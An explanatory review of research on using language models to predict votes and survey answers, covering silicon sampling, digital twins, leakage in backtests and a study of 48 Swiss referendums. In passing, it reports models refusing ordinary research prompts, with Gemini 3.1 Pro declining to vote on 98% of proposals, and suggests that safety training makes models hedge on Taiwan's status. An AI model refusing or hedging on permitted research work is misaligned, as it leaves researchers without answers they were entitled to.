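# Can Language Models Predict How Groups Will Vote or Respond to Proposals?

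## What is predicted, and how a model is asked to predict it

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. Since about 2022, political scientists, pollsters and companies have also used these models to predict what people think. They ask a model how an electorate will divide on a ballot measure, how a committee will vote, or how residents will respond to a new parking rule, often instead of asking the people themselves. Much of the appeal is cost. Fewer people answer pollsters than used to, interviews are expensive, and a model can fill in tens of thousands of questionnaires for a few hundred dollars. The practice is usually called "silicon sampling", a name from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI's GPT-3 answered American election surveys in place of real participants.

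Whether a language model can predict a vote depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a town will vote on closing its main street to cars. A canvasser wants to know how a particular resident will vote. A pollster wants the percentage split, either for the whole town (the topline) or for a subgroup such as shopkeepers. A journalist mostly wants to know which side will win. The planner who drafted the proposal may be most interested in residents' reasons, such as that delivery vans would have nowhere to stop or that the bus would no longer pass the clinic. A reason like that can be worth hearing even if only one resident in a thousand would give it.

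These four targets need different tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) attribute part of the disagreement over the method to the choice of benchmark, since the same model looks fit on some and unfit on others.

### Why a text predictor might know anything about opinion

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a toy example of an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network to predict the next statement in each. To predict well, the network has to infer the author's type from the start of the article, and it learned to do this without any author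 labels. A simple classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article 98% of the time.

The same is true of text from the internet, though it is much messier than an encyclopedia. People who hold one opinion tend to hold certain others and to mention certain facts about themselves, and a model has to learn some of those links to predict their text well.

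In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) further trained BERT, an early language model, on a week of coronavirus coverage from a single outlet, such as Fox News or the New York Times. They then had it fill in blanks in sentences adapted from survey questions, for example whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The model's scores correlated at 0.458 with the shares of each outlet's audience who chose those answers, against 0.274 for BERT without the extra training. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The scores therefore carry some information about audience opinion, but a correlation of 0.458 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

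### Ways of getting a prediction out of the model

The most common method is to give the model a description of a person, called a **persona prompt**, and ask for that person's answer. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a typical prompt. It tells the model to simulate a survey respondent in a certain country and year, lists the person's answers to several other questions, gives the answer options, and asks for the most likely choice. A model answering from a persona prompt is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of synthetic respondents is called a silicon sample.

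People who write online are not a fair sample of people who vote, so the sample needs weighting. Argyle and colleagues put it as a formula. If V is the vote and B the background of a voter, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

The model estimates how people of a given background vote. A census or a good survey supplies how common that background is, replacing whatever mix the training text contained. If 30% of the town's voters are under 35, and the model estimates that 70% of them and 50% of everyone else will vote yes, the overall estimate is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56% yes. This weighting corrects the mix of backgrounds but not the model's errors about how each group votes.

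Argyle and colleagues copied their backgrounds from real survey participants. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, showed that published group figures can be enough. They drew each trait (race, age, party and so on) at random from its distribution in the group, wrote the traits up in the first person, asked the model the survey question, and counted the answers. Drawing traits separately ignores correlations between them, so some of the simulated people have unlikely combinations of traits. Even so, in all ten runs, Joe Biden's share in the sample was within about 2.3 points of his share among the survey's respondents.

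Researchers also have to choose how to combine many personas' answers into a predicted split. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares having each persona pick one answer and counting the picks with having each persona state probabilities and averaging them. If every persona gives yes a 60% probability, counting each persona's likeliest answer predicts a unanimous yes, while averaging predicts 60%. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averaged stated probabilities to predict the 2024 US presidential election, using 1,000 census-based simulated voters in each of seven swing states and a summary of the candidates' positions in every prompt.

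In **direct estimation**, one asks the model what percentage of a group will choose each option, instead of having it answer as imaginary members of the group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared this with the persona method in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. For each question and group, they made twenty requests with the persona method and one with direct estimation. Direct estimation came closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 question-group combinations. The persona method failed mainly because its answers varied too little, and in many cases all twenty were identical. It did better where the real group was nearly unanimous.

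A **digital twin** is a model given a description drawn from rich data about one real person, such as an interview or years of survey answers, and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds twins from a Dutch household panel. Each twin gets 34 background facts and a model-written summary of the person's answers from before 2023. For each new batch of questions, a search adds the old answers closest in meaning. The twin's answers are then compared with those the same person gave later. Simulating one person goes beyond what Argyle and colleagues claimed, since they wrote that fidelity to groups does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

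**Fine-tuning**, unlike the methods so far, changes the model itself by training it further on past survey results. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American panel. The model receives a group and a question and assigns a probability to each answer option. Training adjusts its internal weights until those probabilities resemble the shares of the group that chose each option in the real survey. In a variant by Kim and Lee, described in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), the model trains on repeated surveys to estimate answers to questions left out in some years.

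**Agent simulation.** Several model instances, each playing a person, exchange arguments before they vote. In Hou, Rao and colleagues' *FedSight AI* (2025) the agents play the members of the committee that sets US interest rates; they receive economic data, debate the options and vote. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put six Korean personas in a room for three rounds and polled them privately before the debate and after each round. They also ran a control in which no agent could see what the others had written. In five of six models the rooms ended up in nearly the same place anyway, so a change of mind after a simulated debate does not show that the debate caused it. (*FlockVote* calls its voters agents too, but they never talk to each other, which makes it a silicon sample in the terms used here.)

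**Ordinary forecasting.** Finally, a model can work as a human forecaster does, without imitating the voters. It takes in polls, news and past results, often through a search engine, and gives a probability that the measure passes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model with access to human forecasts can simply copy them, so its success may owe a good deal to other people's work.

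Researchers can also correct any of these outputs statistically with a small number of real answers.

### One vote, four predictors

Go back to the town, and say that 1,000 people vote and 600 say yes. The table scores four predictors on that vote.

| Predictor | Individuals right | Predicted yes | Miss on the share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 60% | 100% | 40 points | right |
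| Right for 70% of each side | 70% | 54% | 6 points | right |
| Yes at random for 60% | 52% | 60% | none | right |
| Right for 95% of yes voters, 60% of no voters | 81% | 73% | 13 points | right |

In the second row, the predictor correctly identifies 420 of the 600 yes voters and wrongly counts 30% of the 400 no voters, another 120, as yes. Its estimate is therefore 540 yes votes, or 54%. When the error rate is the same on both sides, the estimate moves towards 50% because more voters are misclassified on the larger side.

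The random predictor has no information about individual voters. It matches 360 of the yes voters and 160 of the no voters by chance, 520 in all, and gets the share exactly right because it was given the share. The last predictor is by far the most accurate on individual votes, but it misses the share by more than twice as much as the 70% predictor because most of its errors are in the same direction. All four predictors get the winner right, so that result is little evidence of how good any of them is.

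A good score on one target is little evidence of a good score on another. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one real participant in a European survey. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer of people with the same profile, higher than the real participants' own answers did (0.44). Their correlations with the answers of the real participant each respondent was built from were 0.28 and 0.26. The models gave the answer typical of the profile, which helps predict group averages but does little to predict how one person will answer.

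In the Dutch panel, too, the two scores improved by different amounts. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person and 53.1% with the fullest twin. Between the same two conditions, a standard measure of distance between the predicted and real splits, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.530 to 0.306. Getting each split right would still not be enough for some purposes, such as a campaign's search for a coalition, which also requires knowing which opinions go together. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found that GPT-5.4 came moderately close to Singaporeans' average answers but badly distorted how their opinions were related.

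Predicting the reasons people give is also a separate task from predicting the share who hold each view. The Korean personas missed the real survey by an average of 29 points across demographic groups, but their debates produced varied arguments on both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to find arguments, not to simulate a public. That seems reasonable, although a varied list of arguments is not necessarily the list this public would have given.

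A few measures recur in what follows:

- **Mean absolute error** is the average size of the miss in percentage points, ignoring direction. Misses of 1 and 9 points average 5, and so do misses of 5 and 5.
- **Root-mean-square error** (RMSE) squares the misses, averages them and takes the root. It comes to 6.4 for the first pair and 5 for the second, so it punishes the occasional disaster.
- **Bias** keeps the sign, and shows whether the misses lean one way.
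- **Earth-mover's distance**, also called Wasserstein distance, suits answers on a scale. It measures how many people would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the predicted split into the real one.
- **The Brier score** is for probabilities: the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0.

Vote share and margin are easy to confuse. A forecast of 54–46 for a 60–40 result misses the share by 6 points and the margin by 12. Counting winners can also mislead, because a narrow miss counts as much as a wide one. *FlockVote* got six of seven states right and missed only Nevada, where it had Kamala Harris ahead by 0.17 points. Its error on the vote share there may have been very small.

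### Backtests, leakage and baselines

Most studies are backtests, in which the result of the vote or survey already existed when the researchers asked the model to predict it. Backtests are quick and cheap, but they risk leakage, where the model has already seen the result, or reports of it, in training or through search. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own test, which used a survey published in March 2023 and a model whose training data ran to October 2023.

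Leakage is hard to prevent. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events fails because models cannot reliably distinguish which of their knowledge is too recent. Date filters on search also fail. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got results about US politics, even though the date became associated with US politics only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

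Even a slight memory of the result can make a model's forecasts look much more accurate, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calculates by how much. Suppose a forecast made without any memory of the result gives a measure a 60% chance and it passes, for a Brier score of 0.4² = 0.16. If half-remembered coverage moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.2² = 0.04, a three-quarters reduction in error. The paper also shows that the usual check, comparing scores before and after the end of a model's training data, cannot establish whether a model has leakage. Four of five leading models looked contaminated on questions whose answers they could not have seen, because models legitimately know more about events close to that date.

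The clean alternative is a forward test, in which the researchers fix the prediction before the result exists. Without a known outcome, they also can't unintentionally settle on the prompt that reproduces it.

A score also needs a baseline, a simple rule or existing method that a useful prediction has to beat. If a council approves 95% of the motions before it, a rule that always predicts approval is right 95% of the time. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for twins with rich personal data, but personas with demographics alone scored 0.746 and random answers scored 0.629.

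On their main test, Suh and colleagues measured an earth-mover's distance of 0.178 for a guess that all options are equally popular, and 0.031 for a fresh sample of real respondents, which is about as close as anyone can get. For their largest model, the best prompt reached 0.138 and fine-tuning reached 0.094. Prompting therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the equal guess and the fresh sample, and fine-tuning closed a little over half.

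Polls are the obvious baseline for election forecasts. The survey company Verasight used them in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which tested forecasts from synthetic respondents that were frozen five weeks before the vote. The synthetic forecasts were right about 9 of 14 winners, and the polling averages from the same day were right about 10. On the vote margin, the synthetic forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages.

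## Comparisons with surveys of real people

Most tests of synthetic respondents compare their answers with those of real survey participants, because a single opinion survey produces dozens of results, broken down by party, age and race, while an election produces only one every few years.

### Early results

The best-known favourable result comes from Argyle and colleagues, who tested whether GPT-3 could predict how participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, voted for president. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the correlations between the model's predictions and the real answers were 0.90 to 0.94. These are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each either-or answer depends on whether a person falls above or below a cutoff on a hidden continuous scale. They are usually higher than ordinary correlations. In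 an evenly divided electorate, they would correspond to predicting about 86 to 89% of votes correctly.

That is a good score, but the personas included party and ideology, and few American partisans vote for the other side. The model may have needed little more than the link between party and vote. In a harder test, Argyle and colleagues gave the model eleven of a person's answers and had it predict a twelfth. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that the scoring compared patterns across the whole sample, so it does not show how often the model predicted a particular person's answer correctly.

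Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, were more critical. They had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from cold to warm. The average ratings came close to those in the 2016–2020 election studies. But the synthetic ratings varied too little, and the links between people's traits and their ratings often differed from the real ones. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period. When a real poll moves over three months, opinion may have moved. Here the personas and questions stayed the same, so only the model could have changed. Later papers have mostly cited the study for its accurate averages, as Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) note in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*

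### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight, the survey company behind the Senate forecasts, has run a series of these comparisons since 2025. For the first, it interviewed 1,500 American adults and built a persona from each. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used these personas to test how closely several OpenAI models matched the participants' approval of Donald Trump. The average error per answer option ranged from 4 percentage points for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, to 23 for the worst. GPT-4o-mini predicted that 39% would approve and 60% would disapprove, while 42% of the real participants approved and 55% disapproved.

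Morris then tried a proposal that probably had little coverage in the model's training data, because the debate over it came later. The question was whether to limit cities' power to block dense housing through zoning rules. Among the synthetic respondents, 59% wanted the limits, 41% did not, and nobody was unsure. Among the real ones, 28% wanted them, 43% did not, and 29% didn't know. Excluding the undecided, real support was only 39%, so a politician who relied on the synthetic poll would have wrongly thought the proposal was popular.

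Results were worse on questions outside politics. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) summarise a test of GPT-5.2 with 2,000 respondents and 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 points per answer option. There were 305 options, about six per question, so the average option drew 17% of the answers, and the average error was nearly as large as that share. On questions that allowed several answers, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* identifies options chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents.

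For their 2026 report, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records, which give age, sex, race, education, income and area. They then used statistical models trained on about 15,000 real interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 reasoned through each profile and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. Finally, they weighted the sample to match the population. The average error was 6.6 points, but errors varied a lot between questions. The table shows 11 of the 16 questions.

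| Question | Average miss per answer option (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, Democrat or Republican | 1.8 |
| Trump's job approval | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Military operations against Iran | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Considering a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
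| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The top two misses are close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would show by chance. But an average miss of 2.1 points across three options can mean a miss of 6 points on the gap between approval and disapproval. Morris and colleagues explain the pattern by partisanship. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in those two answers, and the model has learned those links. It does worse when the answer depends on recent news, knowledge of an issue, or unsettled preferences.

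This explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't fit every result in the table. Mass deportation is about as partisan and familiar as any American political question, yet the error was 9.2 points. The Iran question concerned recent events, and the error was half that. It seems safer to say that the method has worked on a couple of heavily polled partisan questions than that it works on partisan questions in general.

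The prompt also told the model to expect "don't know" from 2 to 5% of people on presidential approval and from 18 to 35% on obscure policies. These ranges address the zoning failure, but the pollsters supplied them, along with the 15,000 interviews. Those interviews would cost around $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel, so this was not a cheap replacement for asking people.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, published its own test of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly overall. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins made some answers look nearly universal.

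Even an accurate estimate of an overall survey result is useful only if there is no easier way to get it. For Trump's approval rating, one can look up last week's polls. For European countries, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared a model's country averages with the average of neighbouring countries' survey results, and found that the neighbours' average was the better estimate.

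### Small groups

Synthetic respondents are most appealing where real ones are hard to find. A national poll of 1,000 Americans may include fewer than ten Black Republicans, while a model can produce any number of them. Shor and colleagues tested whether such answers are any good, using 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a very large academic survey. (The abstract counts 18 models, though the tables list about thirty.) These are the results for GPT-3.5:

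| Group | Real participants | Average miss on support (points) | Questions with the right side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The survey's figure for Black Republicans is uncertain because it is based on only 121 people, but sampling error would explain an average miss of at most 4 points. The model was no better than random guessing at identifying which side was ahead.

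Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls for rarer groups. But in their results, party seems to matter more than rarity, at least for the size of the error, which was slightly larger for Republicans as a whole than for Black Republicans. Every model they list had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Smith and colleagues also found especially large errors for Republicans, and for Black adults. In Morris's 2025 test, the best model put disapproval of Trump among Black respondents at 85%, when the real figure was 70%.

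Gong and colleagues found a milder version of this with direct estimation. The earth-mover's distance from the real answers averaged 0.090 and was about 0.016 higher for very conservative groups than for moderates. Race and gender made almost no difference, but the study divided people only into white and non-white, so it could easily have missed an error specific to Black Americans. Lam and colleagues cite an earlier study of Singapore in which the personas that did best were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

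A model's estimate for the whole population can be fairly accurate even when its estimates for groups are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In Verasight's 2026 test, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. The model put both parties too close to an even split. If it has too few Democrats disapproving of Trump and too few Republicans approving, the national figure can still come out about right. This doesn't help a campaign that wants to know which voters to talk to.

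Pew found the opposite error, with twins exaggerating the differences between demographic groups. The way Verasight built its simulated people may explain some of the disagreement. It predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which probably produced some Republicans with a Democratic voting record. A language model would reasonably place such people near the middle.

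### Rearranging the prompt

The order in which a persona prompt lists a person's traits can change a model's estimates, though it should make no difference. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about the same 200 people in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of support were at least 10 points apart. The widest range was on limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where support ran from 21% to 41%. Support for cutting police spending ran from 36% to 52%, so the order alone could decide which side appeared to be ahead.

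Those are the extremes of 100 attempts. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical attempt falls from the average, was between 1 and 4 points. In a real poll of 1,000 people on an evenly split question, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Part of the spread may come from the model's ordinary randomness, as each attempt had only 200 respondents. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so newer ones may vary less. Still, a user who writes one prompt and runs it once cannot see this error, and adding more synthetic respondents with the traits in the same order would not reveal it.

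Larger changes to the prompt also affect accuracy, but not consistently. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) compared four combinations of model and prompt on three questions, and a different combination was most accurate on each. The one that came within a point on the vote for Congress was the least accurate on Trump's approval. A prompt tuned on a question with a known answer may therefore not work well on a new one.

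They conclude that researchers cannot know in advance whether a given set-up will help or hurt. Gong and colleagues offer some evidence against that, at least for direct estimation. They trained a statistical model to predict the size of the error from the question's wording and the group concerned. On questions not used in training, the model accounted for about 53% of the variation in error. Rewording the request had only small effects. For synthetic respondents, the same approach did worse than predicting the average error every time. If the result for direct estimation holds for other language models, a pollster could use direct estimation where the predicted error is small and interview people where it is large.

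### Individual people in Taiwan and Chile

Most of these tests use American surveys, which English-language text covers unusually well. Ku and colleagues used a Taiwanese telephone survey taken after the 2024 elections. They gave three open models each participant's demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict that person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included how the whole population had answered, so the test measured how well the models predicted individuals' answers rather than overall results.

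Always giving the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. A simple statistical model that knew only demographics reached 47.0%, which suggests that personas built from demographics alone would add little. The best language model, Qwen3.5, reached 52.1%. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 of the real participants. The 28 answers therefore contained useful information, and Qwen3.5 gained a little under half as much from them as the random forest did, which is quite good for a model with no training on this survey.

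Some political questions were much harder for the language models than others. On which party would do most for welfare, they averaged 67% accuracy, about the same as the random forest. On where a person stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, the central division in Taiwanese politics, they averaged 23%, compared with 56% for the random forest. They did this poorly even though the prompt included the person's answers on national identity and on how soon independence or unification should come. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on a sensitive subject. The question's eleven-point scale makes an exact match hard, but the random forest had to predict answers on the same scale.

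They also looked at Bisbee and colleagues' criticism that language models' answers vary too little. Answers from the two better language models varied about 85% as much as real people's answers, and those from the random forest only 72% as much, so the problem is not unique to language models.

In Chile, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared four models with 1,482 face-to-face interviews from 2024. They report excellent results for questions about trust. On trust in political parties, three of the four models matched 94% of people's answers. But all three had identical scores on every measure, the same scores they would get by giving the majority answer for everyone. Almost all Chileans distrust political parties, and the models apparently predicted that everyone does. This is adequate for estimating the overall percentage, which it misses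 by 6 points, but it cannot identify the 6% who answered differently. On the state of the economy, where people disagreed more, accuracy ranged from 44% to 55% across thirteen models.

Matching real answers one question at a time is also easier than producing a believable person's full set of answers. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested six models on two American surveys, measuring how far each real participant's full set of answers was from the nearest synthetic participant's. Under the main settings, all six models did worse than a method that picks each answer separately at random, in proportion to how often real participants gave it. This method has the advantage of using the real survey results, which a user of synthetic respondents doesn't have. It should still be easy to beat, because it ignores how a person's answers relate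 to one another.

### Newer models and more personal data

The evidence so far mostly suggests that newer models are no more accurate than older ones, although people who sell or defend synthetic respondents often attribute poor results to old models or personas with too little detail. In Shor and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 missed national support by 10.2 points on average and GPT-5 mini by 14.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash missed by 8.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by 9.0. Very small models do worse (Llama 3.2 3B missed by 20.9), but beyond that, larger models are not reliably more accurate. In Taiwan, the largest of the three models came second to one less than a quarter of its size.

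Verasight also found that newer or larger models were not consistently more accurate. In 2025, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini on Verasight's first test. In 2026, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version did about equally well, and combining a GPT model with a Claude model left the error essentially unchanged. Having the model reason step by step about each person did help, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. These results give no reason to assume that later models will do better, but they don't rule it out, especially as many of the newer models in these tests are cheap versions.

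Using more synthetic respondents barely helps. Going from 500 to 5,000 reduced Morris and colleagues' average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger sample reduces random error, but nearly all of the error here came from the model and how the personas were built.

The case for more personal data is stronger, but it depends on what is being predicted. Jia and colleagues' Dutch twins did better on both individual answers and overall splits when they had more information. Ku and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews. Those twins matched people's answers to a general social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers on a second attempt. But such long interviews are expensive, and Morris and colleagues note that these twins were not significantly better than ordinary personas on personality questions or economic games.

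*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports less encouraging results from using large amounts of survey data. Its 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. On average, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.20, and they were modestly more accurate than the plain model's.

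Giving the model more data can make its estimates of the overall totals worse. In 2025, Morris and colleagues gave the model each person's voting record and real opinion of Trump's tariffs. Adding the opinion improved the match with individuals but did not fix the totals, and sometimes worsened them. Showing the model 50 real people with their answers raised the average error in Morris's first test from 4 points to 6. In 2026, adding current news made the estimates worse on most questions, because the model used the news summary as a guide to how every synthetic respondent should answer.

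An ordinary statistical model learns from the survey itself how much each trait should count, while a language model relies on what it learned from text and can easily give too much weight to a new fact in the prompt. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied far too heavily on party. Fine-tuning might correct this, but for a new issue it would require interviewing people about that issue first.

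### Who runs the tests

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains if synthetic ones look bad. Pew doesn't sell its surveys in the same way, but it has invested heavily in a human panel and holds that measuring public opinion requires talking to the public. StatSocial, a marketing company with the opposite interest, compared its digital twins with published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen. In *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, it claims an average error of 3.3 points for the twins, against 5 to 6 points for traditional opt-in panels.

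Both sides have an interest in the result. That doesn't mean their numbers are wrong, but an average depends heavily on the choice of questions. If Verasight had reported only its two best questions in 2026, its average error would have been about 2 points, lower than StatSocial's. Instead it listed all sixteen, along with their wording, its prompt and its successes, which makes its results easier to trust than a single average. University researchers with no panel to sell, such as Shor and colleagues, found similar weaknesses.

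Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, also reports favourable results from a study led by the London School of Economics and New York University. The study compared one synthetic platform with seven online services that supply human participants. It used 7,755 people in Britain, and the platform's results closely matched those from the human panels. This matters to market researchers, who would otherwise use one of those services. It is weaker evidence that the platform reflects the views of the British public, because online samples can share errors. Opt-in panels also attract fraud, and the Pew Research Center warns that one person could use AI to fill in hundreds of paid surveys a day.

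A buyer can avoid most of these problems by running a small test. The buyer writes questions that have no published results, gets the synthetic answers in writing, and then asks a few hundred real people the same questions. The questions should be about the kind of proposal the buyer cares about, since good results on presidential approval are weak evidence of accuracy on a zoning rule.

### Survey answers, leaked polls and votes

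There are thousands of polls of Trump's approval, and models have been trained on many of them. A close match on that question may therefore partly reflect memorization. It is hard to say how much, because the most-polled questions also tend to be the most partisan, and a model could get those right by inference. Since the results of old surveys may be in the training data, a poor match on one is more informative than a close match. Shor and colleagues chose a survey from 2021 because they were reasonably sure that all their models' training data covered that year, and the errors were still large.

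Even a model that matched a survey perfectly might not predict how people will vote. Survey participants can answer "don't know", have often given the matter little thought, and may not vote at all. Verasight's 2026 test included a question on how likely people were to vote. The average error was 4.3 points, measured against what people said about voting rather than whether they voted.

Suppose 60% of a town's residents support closing the main street to cars, and a synthetic poll gets this exactly right. If 40% of the supporters vote and 70% of the opponents do, the proposal loses 54% to 46%.

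## Replays of referendums and elections already held

A replay tests a model's predictions against the result of a real past vote. Official results record how the people who turned out voted, so a replay avoids the gap between what people tell pollsters and how they vote. But models train on newspapers and encyclopedias that report the results of national votes, so leakage is a bigger worry than with most survey questions.

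### Nine models and 48 Swiss votes

Switzerland holds about a fifth of the world's national referendums. Before each one, citizens receive an official booklet with a summary of the proposal, some background, the arguments for and against, and the government's recommendation. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models of early 2026 the booklets for 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. The votes covered subjects such as face coverings, climate law and electronic identity cards.

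Barmettler told the models to vote yes or no, not to forecast the result, so the scores measure how often a model's own vote matched the majority of Swiss voters. This isn't quite prediction, since a model could vote for a proposal it expected to fail. But people rely on the same kind of agreement when they treat a chatbot's opinion of a proposal as a guide to public opinion.

Each model received every proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The proposals came at three levels of detail: the summary alone, the summary with background, and the whole booklet with both sides' arguments. The main results come from the German summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of those, so the table covers the other eight models. Close votes are the 13 in which the winning side got 55% or less, and clear votes are those in which it got more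 than 60%. The last column shows the share of proposals on which a model gave the same answer in all four languages.

| Model | Voted yes | Agreed with voters | Close votes | Clear votes | Same in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 97.9% | 92.3% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 85.1% | 69.2% | 96.2% | 83.3% |
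| Command A | 50% | 79.2% | 53.8% | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 72.9% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 70.8% | 53.8% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 69.6% | 38.5% | 88.0% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 60.4% | 53.8% | 74.1% | 83.3% |

Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40. They rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as an aversion to change rather than a political leaning. The study's figures imply that voters accepted 22 of the 48 proposals and that all eleven of the models' yes votes were for proposals that passed.

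Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. Llama answered yes to 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral answered yes to 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss vote differently on subjects such as Europe, welfare and the army. The models' answers did not follow that divide, so asking a model in French does not show what French speakers think.

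Extra detail made much less difference. Models gave the same answer at all three levels of detail on 81 to 96% of proposals, even though only the full booklet included the arguments for and against. If the models' answers depended on the merits of the proposals, one might expect the arguments to change more votes. Grok was the main exception, and its yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full booklet.

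### What simple rules would have scored

Voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals, so always voting no would have matched the result 54% of the time. Grok matched it 60.4% of the time, which is only three more proposals.

Predicting that the government's side will win is a stronger baseline. According to Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau's *World of Referendums 2024*, the government has won more than 75% of national votes in all but three legislative periods since 1979. Only 10.4% of popular initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures, passed between 1970 and 2024.

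The government did somewhat worse in the years that Barmettler tested. The Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes* shows that in February 2022 voters rejected a media subsidy law and a cut in stamp duty and accepted a ban on tobacco advertising aimed at young people, all against the government's advice. That May, Jans (2022) noted in *Yes, yes and again yes* that the authorities had won less often than usual since the previous election. From 2021 to 2025, the government's side won 31 of 44 votes (70%), and voters rejected 14 of 18 initiatives.

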